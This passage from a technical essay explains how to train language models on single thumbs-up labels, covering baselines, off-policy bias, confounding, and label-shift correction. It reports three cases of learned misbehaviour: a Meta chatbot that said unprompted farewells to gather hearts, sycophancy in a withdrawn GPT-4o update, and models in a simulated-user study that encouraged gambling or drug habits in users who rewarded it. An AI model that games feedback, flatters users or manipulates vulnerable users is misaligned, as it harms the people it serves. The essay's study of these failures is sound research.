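A bad baseline does make individual updates noisier. If the size of the score function is unrelated to the label, the average squared size of an update is proportional to

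$$\pi(x)\bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr) + \bigl(\pi(x)-b(x)\bigr)^2.$$

At an approval rate of 0.8 or 0.2, the mean squared difference between the label (1 or 0) and the baseline is 0.16 if the baseline is the prompt's own approval rate and 0.25 if it is 0.5. The shared baseline makes the noise 56% larger, and a developer could make up for that with about 56% more labels. For a company with millions of conversations a day, that may be cheaper than building a model to estimate approval rates.

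The prompt's own rate is not always the least noisy baseline. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. If the policy picks the successful action with probability $p$, the variance of the update is $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the exact success rate as the baseline and $p(1-p)^3$ with no baseline. The exact rate is worse whenever $p$ is above 2/3. Extending the calculation to any constant baseline $b$ gives a variance of $p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$, so in this example a fixed baseline of 0.5 gives a quarter of the variance that the exact rate does. The score function is larger for the rarer action here, which breaks the assumption behind the 56% figure. Such a simple relation between score and reward seems less likely in a language model, which has a huge number of possible responses.

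### How bias appears in a fixed log

The proof requires the responses to come from the policy that is being trained. A log meets this condition only at the first step. After that, the policy changes and the logged responses stay the same, so the average score over the log is no longer zero. If the reference policy wrote the log, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = -\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta\bigr).$$

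This quantity multiplies any error in the baseline. The error pulls the policy back towards the reference policy on prompts whose approval rate is above the shared baseline, and pushes it further away on prompts whose rate is below it, whether or not the change is an improvement.

In the example with responses A and B, with a baseline of 0.5, the average push on the log-odds of A starts at 0.05 on both prompts, as the zero-mean argument predicts. Once A has risen from 50% to 60%, the push is 0.02 on the easy prompt and 0.08 on the hard one. When A reaches 67%, the push is zero on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one. This also explains the 67% in the KTO example, because with a small β, KTO's logistic curve is nearly flat and its updates are close to these.

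How much the bias matters therefore depends on how far the policy moves. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that classical theory still guarantees improvement from an approximate gradient if the trained policy stays close enough to the one that produced the data. One short pass through a log at a low learning rate may keep the policy that close, but there is less reason to expect this after several passes or with a log from last year's model.

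Another remedy is to weight each response by $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, so that the logged responses can stand in for a sample from the current policy. With exact weights, the baseline again has no effect on average. But the weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and a few responses can dominate the rest. Developers usually cap the weights to prevent this, but Han and Hu point out that capping brings back the dependence on the baseline. For one form of capping, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the extra term equals the baseline times the average score weighted by the part of each ratio that the cap removed.

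Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that there are few other solutions. They study a broad class of policy-gradient updates on data from another policy and ask when these updates leave the optimal policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, this requires weights proportional to the full ratio for the whole response wherever the reward differs from the baseline. With a KL penalty, the one alternative is a baseline equal to the best penalised value achievable on each prompt. A constant shared across prompts meets that condition only if this value is the same for all of them.

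They also find that deliberately shifting the baseline away from its correct value by a constant can make training more cautious where the data is sparse, which offline reinforcement learning calls *pessimism*. But a shared reference point of 0.5 is too low for the poem prompt and too high for the bug prompt, so it shifts their baselines in opposite directions and can make training more cautious for at most one of them.

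### A learned value for each prompt

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, build a reference point for each prompt into a method for single labels. They call it Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO, which is unrelated to DDRO and RDRO despite the name. DRO uses the relation given earlier: at the optimum, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x). With $V(x)$ for β log Z(x), the loss is the squared failure of this equation:

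$$L(\theta, V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(R(x,y) - V(x) - r_\theta(x,y)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A second neural network learns $V(x)$ from the prompt while the language model learns the policy. Richemond and colleagues prove that, if the data covers the same responses as the reference policy, the loss has only one minimum, at the optimal policy and its correct $V$.

With 0/1 labels from the reference policy, the best $V(x)$ at the start of training is exactly the approval rate, because all implicit rewards are zero and only the average label remains. As training goes on, it rises to

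$$V^*(x) = \beta \log \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{a(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the example with β = 0.1, the final values are 0.84 on the easy prompt and 0.24 on the hard one, a little above the approval rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Response A ends up with a probability of 88% on both prompts. DRO uses the label itself as the reward, so prompts with the same gap in approval between responses get the same policy.

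Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for treating the normalising factor as constant across the prompts in a batch. They also stress that $V(x)$ is more than a way to reduce noise, since removing it would bias training on responses from another policy. Their bound on the effect of a wrong $V$ agrees with the argument about fresh responses. If $V$ stays fixed at an approximate value, the log-probability of any response is off by at most

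$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_y \left|\bigl(V^{\pi}(x) - V(x)\bigr)\left(1 - \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)\right|,$$

where μ is the policy that wrote the data and $V^{\pi}$ is the best value for the trained policy. The bound is zero if the trained policy still equals μ. If $V$ is off by 0.3, β is 0.1 and the policy has made some response 20% more likely than μ did, with no larger relative change elsewhere, the bound is 1.2. That would allow a threefold error in probability. A small β magnifies mistakes in the reference point.

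In the DRO paper's experiments, a judge model preferred DRO's responses to KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference point, because DRO may have won partly by having more information. It trained on numerical scores, while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the average in its batch.

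They also compared DRO with a version that used a single value per batch, which is closer to the question here. The full version beat the starting model 76.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the single-value version, and won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two. However, the paper describes the full version inconsistently, as using a separate value for each token in one place and a value that depends on the model's input in another. A separate value for each token could help for reasons unrelated to approval rates, so the result suggests a modest benefit from a more flexible reference point but doesn't isolate the benefit of having one per prompt.

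### Averages over a group of responses

When a developer can get rewards for several responses to the same prompt, no second network is necessary. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $G$ responses from the model and compares each one's reward with the average of the others:

$$R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

If one response out of four earns approval, it gets 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, which the zero-mean proof requires. Han and Hu show that subtracting the average of the whole group gives the same update multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, and adjusting the learning rate can offset that factor.

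Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common in training on mathematics and code, subtracts the group average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For 0/1 rewards and large groups, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))}$, where π(x) is now the current policy's success rate. An approved response then gets $\sqrt{(1-\pi)/\pi}$ and a disapproved one gets $-\sqrt{\pi/(1-\pi)}$.

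| Success rate | Approved response | Disapproved response | Weight of the prompt, relative to a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +4.36 | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | +2 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | −2 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −9.95 | 5.0 |

Subtracting the average removes the prompt's offset, but dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. The average update becomes the gradient of π(x) divided by $\sqrt{\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))}$. This is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\pi(x)}$, so GRPO roughly maximises the average of that function instead of the average success rate. The division changes which prompts have the most influence when their updates to the same parameters conflict, but it doesn't make the model prefer the wrong response to a given prompt. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, is practically equivalent to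 RLOO, according to Han and Hu.

None of these methods works on a log with one response per prompt. RLOO would have no other responses to average. With the whole-group average, the baseline would be the response's own label, so the difference would always be zero. Richemond and colleagues have the same problem when they try to eliminate $V(x)$ from DRO. The resulting loss is the variance of $R - r_\theta$ over responses to the same prompt, which can't be estimated from one response. They tried the variance across a batch of different prompts instead, which amounts to using a shared reference point. This improved on the starting model, but did less well than learning $V(x)$.

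Generating more responses to the logged prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself, since no user has rated the new responses. A developer could train a separate classifier on the log and use its log-odds to score new groups of responses. The offset for each prompt would then cancel when RLOO subtracts the average, as it did when Sun and colleagues chose the best of 500. This approach depends on the classifier being accurate on responses that may differ considerably from the logged ones, and it is more complicated than training directly on labels.

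### A fixed break-even rate at Cursor

The code editor Cursor uses a single constant in training on a very large scale. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

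$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion when $p$ is above 25% and by staying silent otherwise. The threshold is the same for every programmer, language and file. (The real reward is more complicated, and takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

The 0.25 reflects a judgment about how often suggestions must be useful to justify interrupting the programmer. It isn't an estimate of how often programmers accept suggestions, though it looks like a shared approval rate. Because the model can also show nothing, the constant serves a purpose here that it doesn't serve in KTO or BCO. If Cursor subtracted each situation's own acceptance rate from the reward for a suggestion, but still gave 0 for silence, the average suggestion in every situation would earn the same reward as silence, so the model would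 have no reason to stay quiet where programmers reject nearly everything.

Cursor also avoids the bias of a fixed log by collecting fresh data. Its model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues say it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather data for the next training step. They need fresh data because their formula for the gradient works only with suggestions from the version they are training. With such data, subtracting a further constant from the rewards of all actions, including silence, would not change the average update.

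The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore. A separate baseline for each situation might have made the updates less noisy, but Cursor didn't report a comparison with one. Its results show that one constant can work well when the model learns from fresh responses, even with only one label per situation.

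## How a prompt's approval rate turns into a preference for a response style

Differences in approval rate can also change how a model writes. Suppose a model is warm in casual chats and terse with bug reports, and users approve of its chats far more often. Warm responses then get a thumbs-up more often than terse ones, even if users don't care about warmth. If training reinforces the warmth, the model will start using it on bug reports too. This is an example of *confounding*. The prompt affects both the response's style and its chance of approval, so the two are correlated even if neither causes the other.

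### A style that helps on no topic

The invented log below has 1,000 labelled responses on each topic.

| | Warm responses | Approved | Plain responses | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Bug reports | 100 | 15 (15%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Both topics | 900 | 655 (73%) | 1,100 | 350 (32%) |

Warmth lowers approval by five points on each topic, yet in the pooled data the approval rate is 41 points higher for warm responses. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A classifier given only the style would estimate that warmth multiplies the odds of approval by 5.7. If it were also given the topic, it would estimate 0.71, which is correct for both topics.

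A language model reads the whole prompt, so it can usually tell a chat from a bug report, but that doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a classifier identifies the topic correctly 90% of the time. When it labels a prompt casual chat, users approve 79% of the warm responses and 63% of the plain ones. When it labels a prompt a bug report, they approve 46% and 22%. Warm responses still have a higher approval rate within each group because warmth is further evidence that the prompt was really a chat. Approval also depends on things that the prompt may reveal much less clearly than its topic, such as the user's mood or whether they are about to leave.

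The log also has to contain enough warm responses to bug reports to show that warmth doesn't help there. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a similar example, in which professional topics nearly always lead to a formal tone. They tested the general problem by training reward models on comparisons in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on examples where the two qualities conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on new examples like the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on such data would hardly have noticed the problem.

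### How the error reaches the trained model

Many developers first train a reward model on the labels and then use its scores to train the language model. If the reward model adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses still gives the same one. A mistaken bonus for warmth can change the choice, because it raises the scores of only the warm responses.

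Training directly on the log gives some protection. Imagine a single shared parameter that raises the log-odds of a warm response on every prompt. With the pooled rate α as the baseline, the average push on this parameter is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{label} - \alpha)\,(s - q(x))\bigr],$$

where $s$ is 1 for a warm response and 0 for a plain one, and $q(x)$ is the share of warm responses that the current model gives to prompt $x$. If the current model wrote the log, α drops out, and only the relation between warmth and approval within each topic remains. In the example the push is −0.006, so the first step correctly makes the model a little less warm.

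Suppose an older model generated the logged responses, and the current one is warm in only 40% of chats instead of 80%. The push becomes +0.055, about nine times as strong and in the wrong direction. The logged chat responses are mostly warm and mostly approved, so training raises their probability as a group, and the shared parameter makes responses to bug reports warmer too.

Styles do spread between prompts in this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Although the reward applied only to that personality, mentions in samples without the personality grew by nearly the same proportion during training. The reward tended to favour creature words even among outputs for the same problem, so confounding didn't cause the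 habit. But a bonus that a style earned through confounding would presumably spread just as easily.

### Meta's Love reactions

The Meta AI study by Han and colleagues is the fullest public account of training on user reactions. The researchers chose the heart-shaped Love reaction partly because it correlated with loyalty. A ten-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. They often did so to close a conversation on a warm note. The reaction rate therefore varied with both the topic and the point in the conversation.

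The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Each example included up to ten turns of conversation, and the researchers added enough hearts to bring their share up to 10%. This makes the rare label easier to learn from, but it multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor, about 111, on every prompt. If chats had a rate of 0.5% and bug reports 0.02%, resampling would change these to about 36% and 2%, and the odds would still be 25 times as high for chats. (Counting silence as a 0 also brings in differences in feedback propensity, a problem that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe.)

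On new conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. But the two messages come from different conversations, so a model that detected only companionship chats and goodbyes might also do well. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the versions' effects on the live heart rate. The mix of prompts can't explain that result, because every version answered the same ones.

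They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, they sampled four responses and trained on the best one. They randomly assigned users to three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
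| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the gains are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. They are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every prompt were independent, even though one user can send many. The gain from the larger weight is still convincing.

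The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, but their responses changed little in length. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the most weight on hearts also said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. For example, when one user typed gibberish several times, it replied with repeated farewells.

P[Love] also penalised some valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused this with a small safety classifier, but it helped only slightly, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. Confounding may explain part of the penalty, since valid refusals usually answer requests for which good responses rarely earn a heart. But someone who asks for something dangerous might well give a heart to a response that supplied it. In that case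 the penalty reflects what users want, and correcting for each prompt's approval rate wouldn't remove it.

### Did the farewells earn the hearts?

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Confounding could explain this, since people give hearts as they leave, which is also when the chatbot says goodbye. One of the paper's examples supports this reading. A user greets the chatbot, and P[Love] gives a high score to a reply that says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day, even though someone who has just said hello probably doesn't want the conversation to end.

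Because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, the live test shows that some of what the model learned raised the heart rate. But it gives little evidence about the effect of "bye". Even if adding the word doubled a response's chance of getting a heart, using it in 2.8% of responses instead of 0.72% would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone. The result could have been much the same if the farewells were useless or even slightly harmful.

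The study measures hearts per message, so the rate can also rise because conversations get shorter. For example, if users give one heart per hundred conversations and conversations average ten messages, the rate is 0.1%. If the average falls to eight messages, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase, although users give no more hearts per conversation. A model that asks fewer questions and says goodbye early could plausibly have this effect.

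Han and colleagues call the farewells *reward hacking*, meaning that the model exploits surface features correlated with positive feedback instead of improving the response. The term fits whether the farewells led users to give hearts or only appeared in responses that got hearts for other reasons, and the study doesn't establish which happened. Meta could find out by adding a farewell to some responses at random, at the same point in similar conversations, and comparing how often responses with and without one receive a heart.

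The researchers worried that a reward model trained on single labels might attribute to the response something the user's prompt had caused. To check, they took pairs of responses from a public dataset, kept one from each pair at random, and trained a classifier on the single labels. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking responses than a model trained on the full pairs, which shows that a model can learn to rank responses from single labels. However, choosing at random between the preferred and rejected responses gives every prompt an expected approval rate of 50%, so the test leaves out the variation in approval rates between prompts that causes confounding.

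*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, gives user reactions a smaller role in training AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found that data on user behaviour stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, so their main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. Of the user signals they tried to predict, they ultimately used only two, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation, to help select responses for fine-tuning. They consider it an open question how to make full use of such signals in reinforcement learning. More data averages out noise, but it may not remove confounding, which can leave a style with undeserved credit.

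The selection procedure generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. An advantage that belongs to the prompt doesn't affect which response scores highest, but it can affect whether that response passes the threshold. If the score includes the prompt's approval rate, responses to kinds of prompt with high approval rates pass more often. The training set then contains more of those prompts and more of the style the model uses on them.

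### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgment. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

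OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation before launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response.

The detailed account doesn't mention approval rates that differ between prompts, but they could have contributed. People who share a poem or a personal plan may receive a lot of agreement and also give thumbs-ups readily, while people with broken code receive corrections and are harder to please. A simpler explanation is that people often prefer agreement to correction on the same prompt.

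Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows from that preference. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the policy that maximises a reward $r$ minus β times the KL penalty, the change in the rate of agreement on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\bigl(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]}.$$

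Agreement increases if agreeing responses tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than other responses to the same prompt. A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt also cancels, so only reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Sycophancy can therefore grow even if every prompt has the same approval rate.

Confounding would add an undeserved bonus for agreement to $r$, with the same effect as a real preference for agreement. Researchers can't distinguish the two by looking at the trained model. They would need to compare how users react to agreeing and disagreeing responses to the same prompt, and the published GPT-4o accounts don't include that comparison.

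### Users who approve easily

Lenient and strict users can cause the same bias as the two topics in the table. If lenient users write chatty prompts and get chatty answers, while strict users write terse prompts and get terse answers, chattiness will look better than it is. If both groups wrote the same prompts and got the same mix of answers, the difference in leniency would add noise to the labels without favouring either style.

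Groups of users can also want different things. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche subjects, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model could wrongly infer that everyone who asks about those subjects wants jargon. In their main experiment, one simulated group judged responses by helpfulness and another by harmlessness, and the reward model received the group as an input. When each group judged only its own type of prompt, accuracy on the other type was just under 55%, barely better than guessing, for all three designs they tried. Accuracy improved when the groups judged some of each other's prompts. So knowing who gave the feedback is of limited use if each kind of user asks only one kind of question.

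*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a few users reward harmful answers. The researchers trained models with repeated rounds of KTO on simulated users. A language model playing the user rated one response per prompt. The researchers pooled the ratings from all users and treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, so easily pleased users could supply more of the thumbs-ups.

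In one setting, users described problems such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot therapist. Some users, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the others appropriate advice. It could use almost any cue to tell the two groups apart. It learned this behaviour faster when gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue than when gameable users' profiles described them as gullible.

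The researchers also ran a version in which the two groups were the same size and began with identical messages, so the model had to infer each user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the model can't tell two groups apart, one group's feedback affects the answers the other receives.

These experiments show how training can tie a behaviour to a cue, but they don't isolate the effect of leniency. Gameable users and other users approve of different responses, so subtracting each user's average approval rate would not remove the incentive to encourage the gameable ones. A test of leniency would need users who agree on which response is better but differ in how readily they press thumbs-up. Real users might also be less predictable than simulated ones, although Williams and colleagues reasonably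 argue that even a small minority like the one they simulated would be enough to cause harm.

*BA-DPO* (2026) tries to remove annotators' biases during training. It simulates sixty annotators who favour responses signed with names from particular groups, each to a different degree. Every model trained with ordinary DPO learned the bias, in every setting tested. Adding a term for the bias, either shared by all annotators or adjusted for each one, removed most of it without moving the model further from the reference policy. But the annotators compared pairs of responses, so differences in their leniency cancelled out. With single labels, a developer would have to estimate each user's leniency as well as their tastes, often from a few clicks.

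## Estimating each prompt's rate and correcting for it

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people is used on the public, most of whom are healthy. The classifier's probabilities of illness are too high because half the people in its training data were sick. A classifier trained on a pooled feedback log can make the same kind of error on a topic whose approval rate differs from α.

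### Label shift

In *label shift*, the share of each label changes between groups, while the features of examples with a given label keep the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, when more patients have the disease but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

To apply this to feedback, let $\phi$ be the features of a rated response and $g$ a group of prompts, such as a topic, with approval rate $\pi_g$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of approval are the group's prior odds, $\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)$, times $p(\phi \mid +)/p(\phi \mid -)$. Under label shift the second factor is the same in every group, so moving from the pooled log to group $g$ only adds a constant to the log-odds:

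$$\log\frac{p_g(+ \mid \phi)}{p_g(- \mid \phi)} = \log\frac{p(+ \mid \phi)}{p(- \mid \phi)} + \log\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} - \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a classifier trained at a pooled rate of 0.5 gives a response a score of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. On a topic with an approval rate of 0.2, the prior odds are 1/4 instead of 1, so the odds fall to 0.375 and the score to 0.27. On a topic with a rate of 0.8, the odds rise to 6 and the score to 0.86.

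### Finding a group's rate without labels

The correction requires the approval rate $\pi_g$. For a common topic, a developer can estimate it by counting labels, but a new topic may have many responses and very few ratings. Under label shift, the developer can estimate the rate from the unrated responses.

Suppose a classifier trained on a log with a pooled approval rate of 0.5 scores every response either 0.8 or 0.2. Approved responses get the higher score 80% of the time, and disapproved ones get it 20% of the time. On the new topic, 32% of responses get the higher score.

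*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed a method that starts by assuming the new rate equals the old one, 0.5, and then repeats two steps. It corrects every score for the assumed rate, then uses the average of the corrected scores as the next assumed rate. In the example, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.28, and eventually settles at 0.2. The method is a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and each round makes the observed scores more likely under the assumed rate.

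Lipton and colleagues' estimator, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), uses only the classifier's decisions. If a score of 0.8 counts as a prediction of approval, the share of such predictions must satisfy

$$0.32 = 0.8\,\pi_g + 0.2\,(1 - \pi_g),$$

which gives $\pi_g = 0.2$ in one step. With more labels there is one such equation per label. BBSE solves them for the ratio of each label's new share to its old share, here 0.4 for approval and 1.6 for disapproval, and the developer can then retrain the classifier with these ratios as weights.

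BBSE works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as long as the classifier predicts approval more often for approved responses than for disapproved ones. The solution divides by the difference between those two frequencies, which is 0.6 here. If the frequencies were 55% and 45%, an error of one point in the observed share would become an error of ten points in $\pi_g$. Lipton and colleagues prove a general error bound that grows as the classifier gets worse at telling the labels apart.

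Saerens and colleagues used artificial data to compare EM with the same equations, which were already a standard method. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on samples in which the shares were unequal. When one class's true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the equations 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% from correcting with the true share.

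EM uses more information than BBSE but relies on the scores being *calibrated*, meaning that 60% of responses with a score of 0.6 earn approval. Modern neural networks often produce scores that aren't calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that EM outperforms BBSE-style retraining on a range of datasets once the scores have been calibrated. It also proves that the likelihood is concave, which removes Saerens and colleagues' worry that EM might stop at a local maximum.

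### When topics are label-shifted groups

Treating topics as label-shifted groups is right when approved responses have the same features on every topic, and disapproved ones do too. The user's next message is a good candidate for such a feature, because the user's opinion causes it, much as a disease causes symptoms. Satisfied people may say thanks whether they asked for a poem or a bug fix, and dissatisfied people may repeat the request.

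The assumption fails for most features of the response itself, because the features that make a response good depend on the topic. Rhythm and imagery make a poem good, for example, but not a bug fix. Features such as line breaks and metaphors also reveal the topic, so the score of a classifier that uses them already includes some of the difference in approval rates, and the correction counts that part twice. If the features fully identify the topic and the classifier correctly gives an average bug fix a score of 0.2, correcting for a rate of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.06.

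The label-shift correction can also fail with features that have nothing to do with the topic. Suppose 80% of poems and 20% of bug fixes are competent, and users approve of 90% of competent responses and 10% of the others on both topics. The approval rates are 0.74 and 0.26, but a competent response has a 90% chance of approval on either topic, so a score of 0.9 needs no correction. The label-shift formula would change it to 0.96 for poems and 0.76 for bug fixes. Lipton and colleagues call this *covariate shift*, where the mix of features changes but the probability of a label given the features doesn't. They say it suits problems where the features cause the label. A response usually causes its rating, so covariate shift is often the better description when approval rates differ because the model is better at some topics than others.

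Selective clicking, on the other hand, can produce exact label shift. If the chance of pressing a button depends only on whether the user is satisfied, satisfied users who press one have the same kinds of conversations as satisfied users who don't. In an earlier example, users approved of 80% of bug fixes, but only half the labels were thumbs-ups. A classifier trained on the rated bug fixes and corrected with EM on all bug fixes, rated or not, could recover the 80%.

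### One label per prompt is enough to learn from

Label-shift estimators give one rate for a whole group, but the losses need π(x) for each prompt, and a typical prompt has only one label. A classifier that sees the prompt and not the response can still learn π(x), because its average squared error splits into two parts. With $\ell$ for the label (1 or 0) and $f(x)$ for the prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell - f(x))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))\bigr].$$

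The second part is the same for every classifier, so the best prediction is π(x), even though no single label equals it. (Logistic regression minimises a different error, which is also lowest at π(x).) In a log where half the prompts have a rate of 0.8 and half have 0.2, perfect predictions have an error of 0.16 and a constant guess of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The error therefore looks large even when the estimates are exactly right.

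In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, on a model's internal activations after it had read a question and before it began to answer. On competition mathematics, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the success rates of two Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a predictor based on the words in the question and 0.27 for one based on its length. A developer who has the policy's weights could probably predict approval rates better from the policy's own activations than from the prompt's text alone.

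For GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, the correlation was 0.58 with little reasoning and 0.40 with a lot. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because as a model improves, more of its success rates cluster near 1 and become harder to rank. Lugoloobi and colleagues also measured this model's rates from only five answers per question, compared with fifty for the Qwen models. Their labels came from checking answers, whereas thumbs also depend on the user's mood and standards, so thumbs are probably harder to predict from the prompt.

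### Calibration and pooling

Correcting for a prompt's approval rate requires an accurate estimate of that rate. If a classifier ranks every prompt correctly but predicts 0.4 where the rate is 0.2, a weight proportional to 1/π(x) will be half what it should be. The developer can check for this error on held-out data by taking the prompts with predictions near 0.2 and seeing whether about 20% of their responses got a thumbs-up.

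Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful estimates, though. A classifier that predicts α for every prompt is calibrated, but using it is the same as assuming a constant rate. A classifier is also calibrated if it predicts 0.2 for a group of prompts where half have a rate of 0.1 and half have a rate of 0.3. Dividing by 0.2 is correct for the group as a whole, but it gives thumbs-ups too much weight on the easier half and too little on the harder half.

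Averaging over similar prompts is an alternative to training a classifier. A baseline in *$V_0$* (2026) estimates a model's success on a question as its average result on the 64 most similar questions. If each neighbour had one thumbs label and the rate were near 0.2, this average would have a standard error of 0.05. Using more neighbours would reduce the error but bring in less similar prompts. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts success on each training question with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives more weight to closer neighbours.

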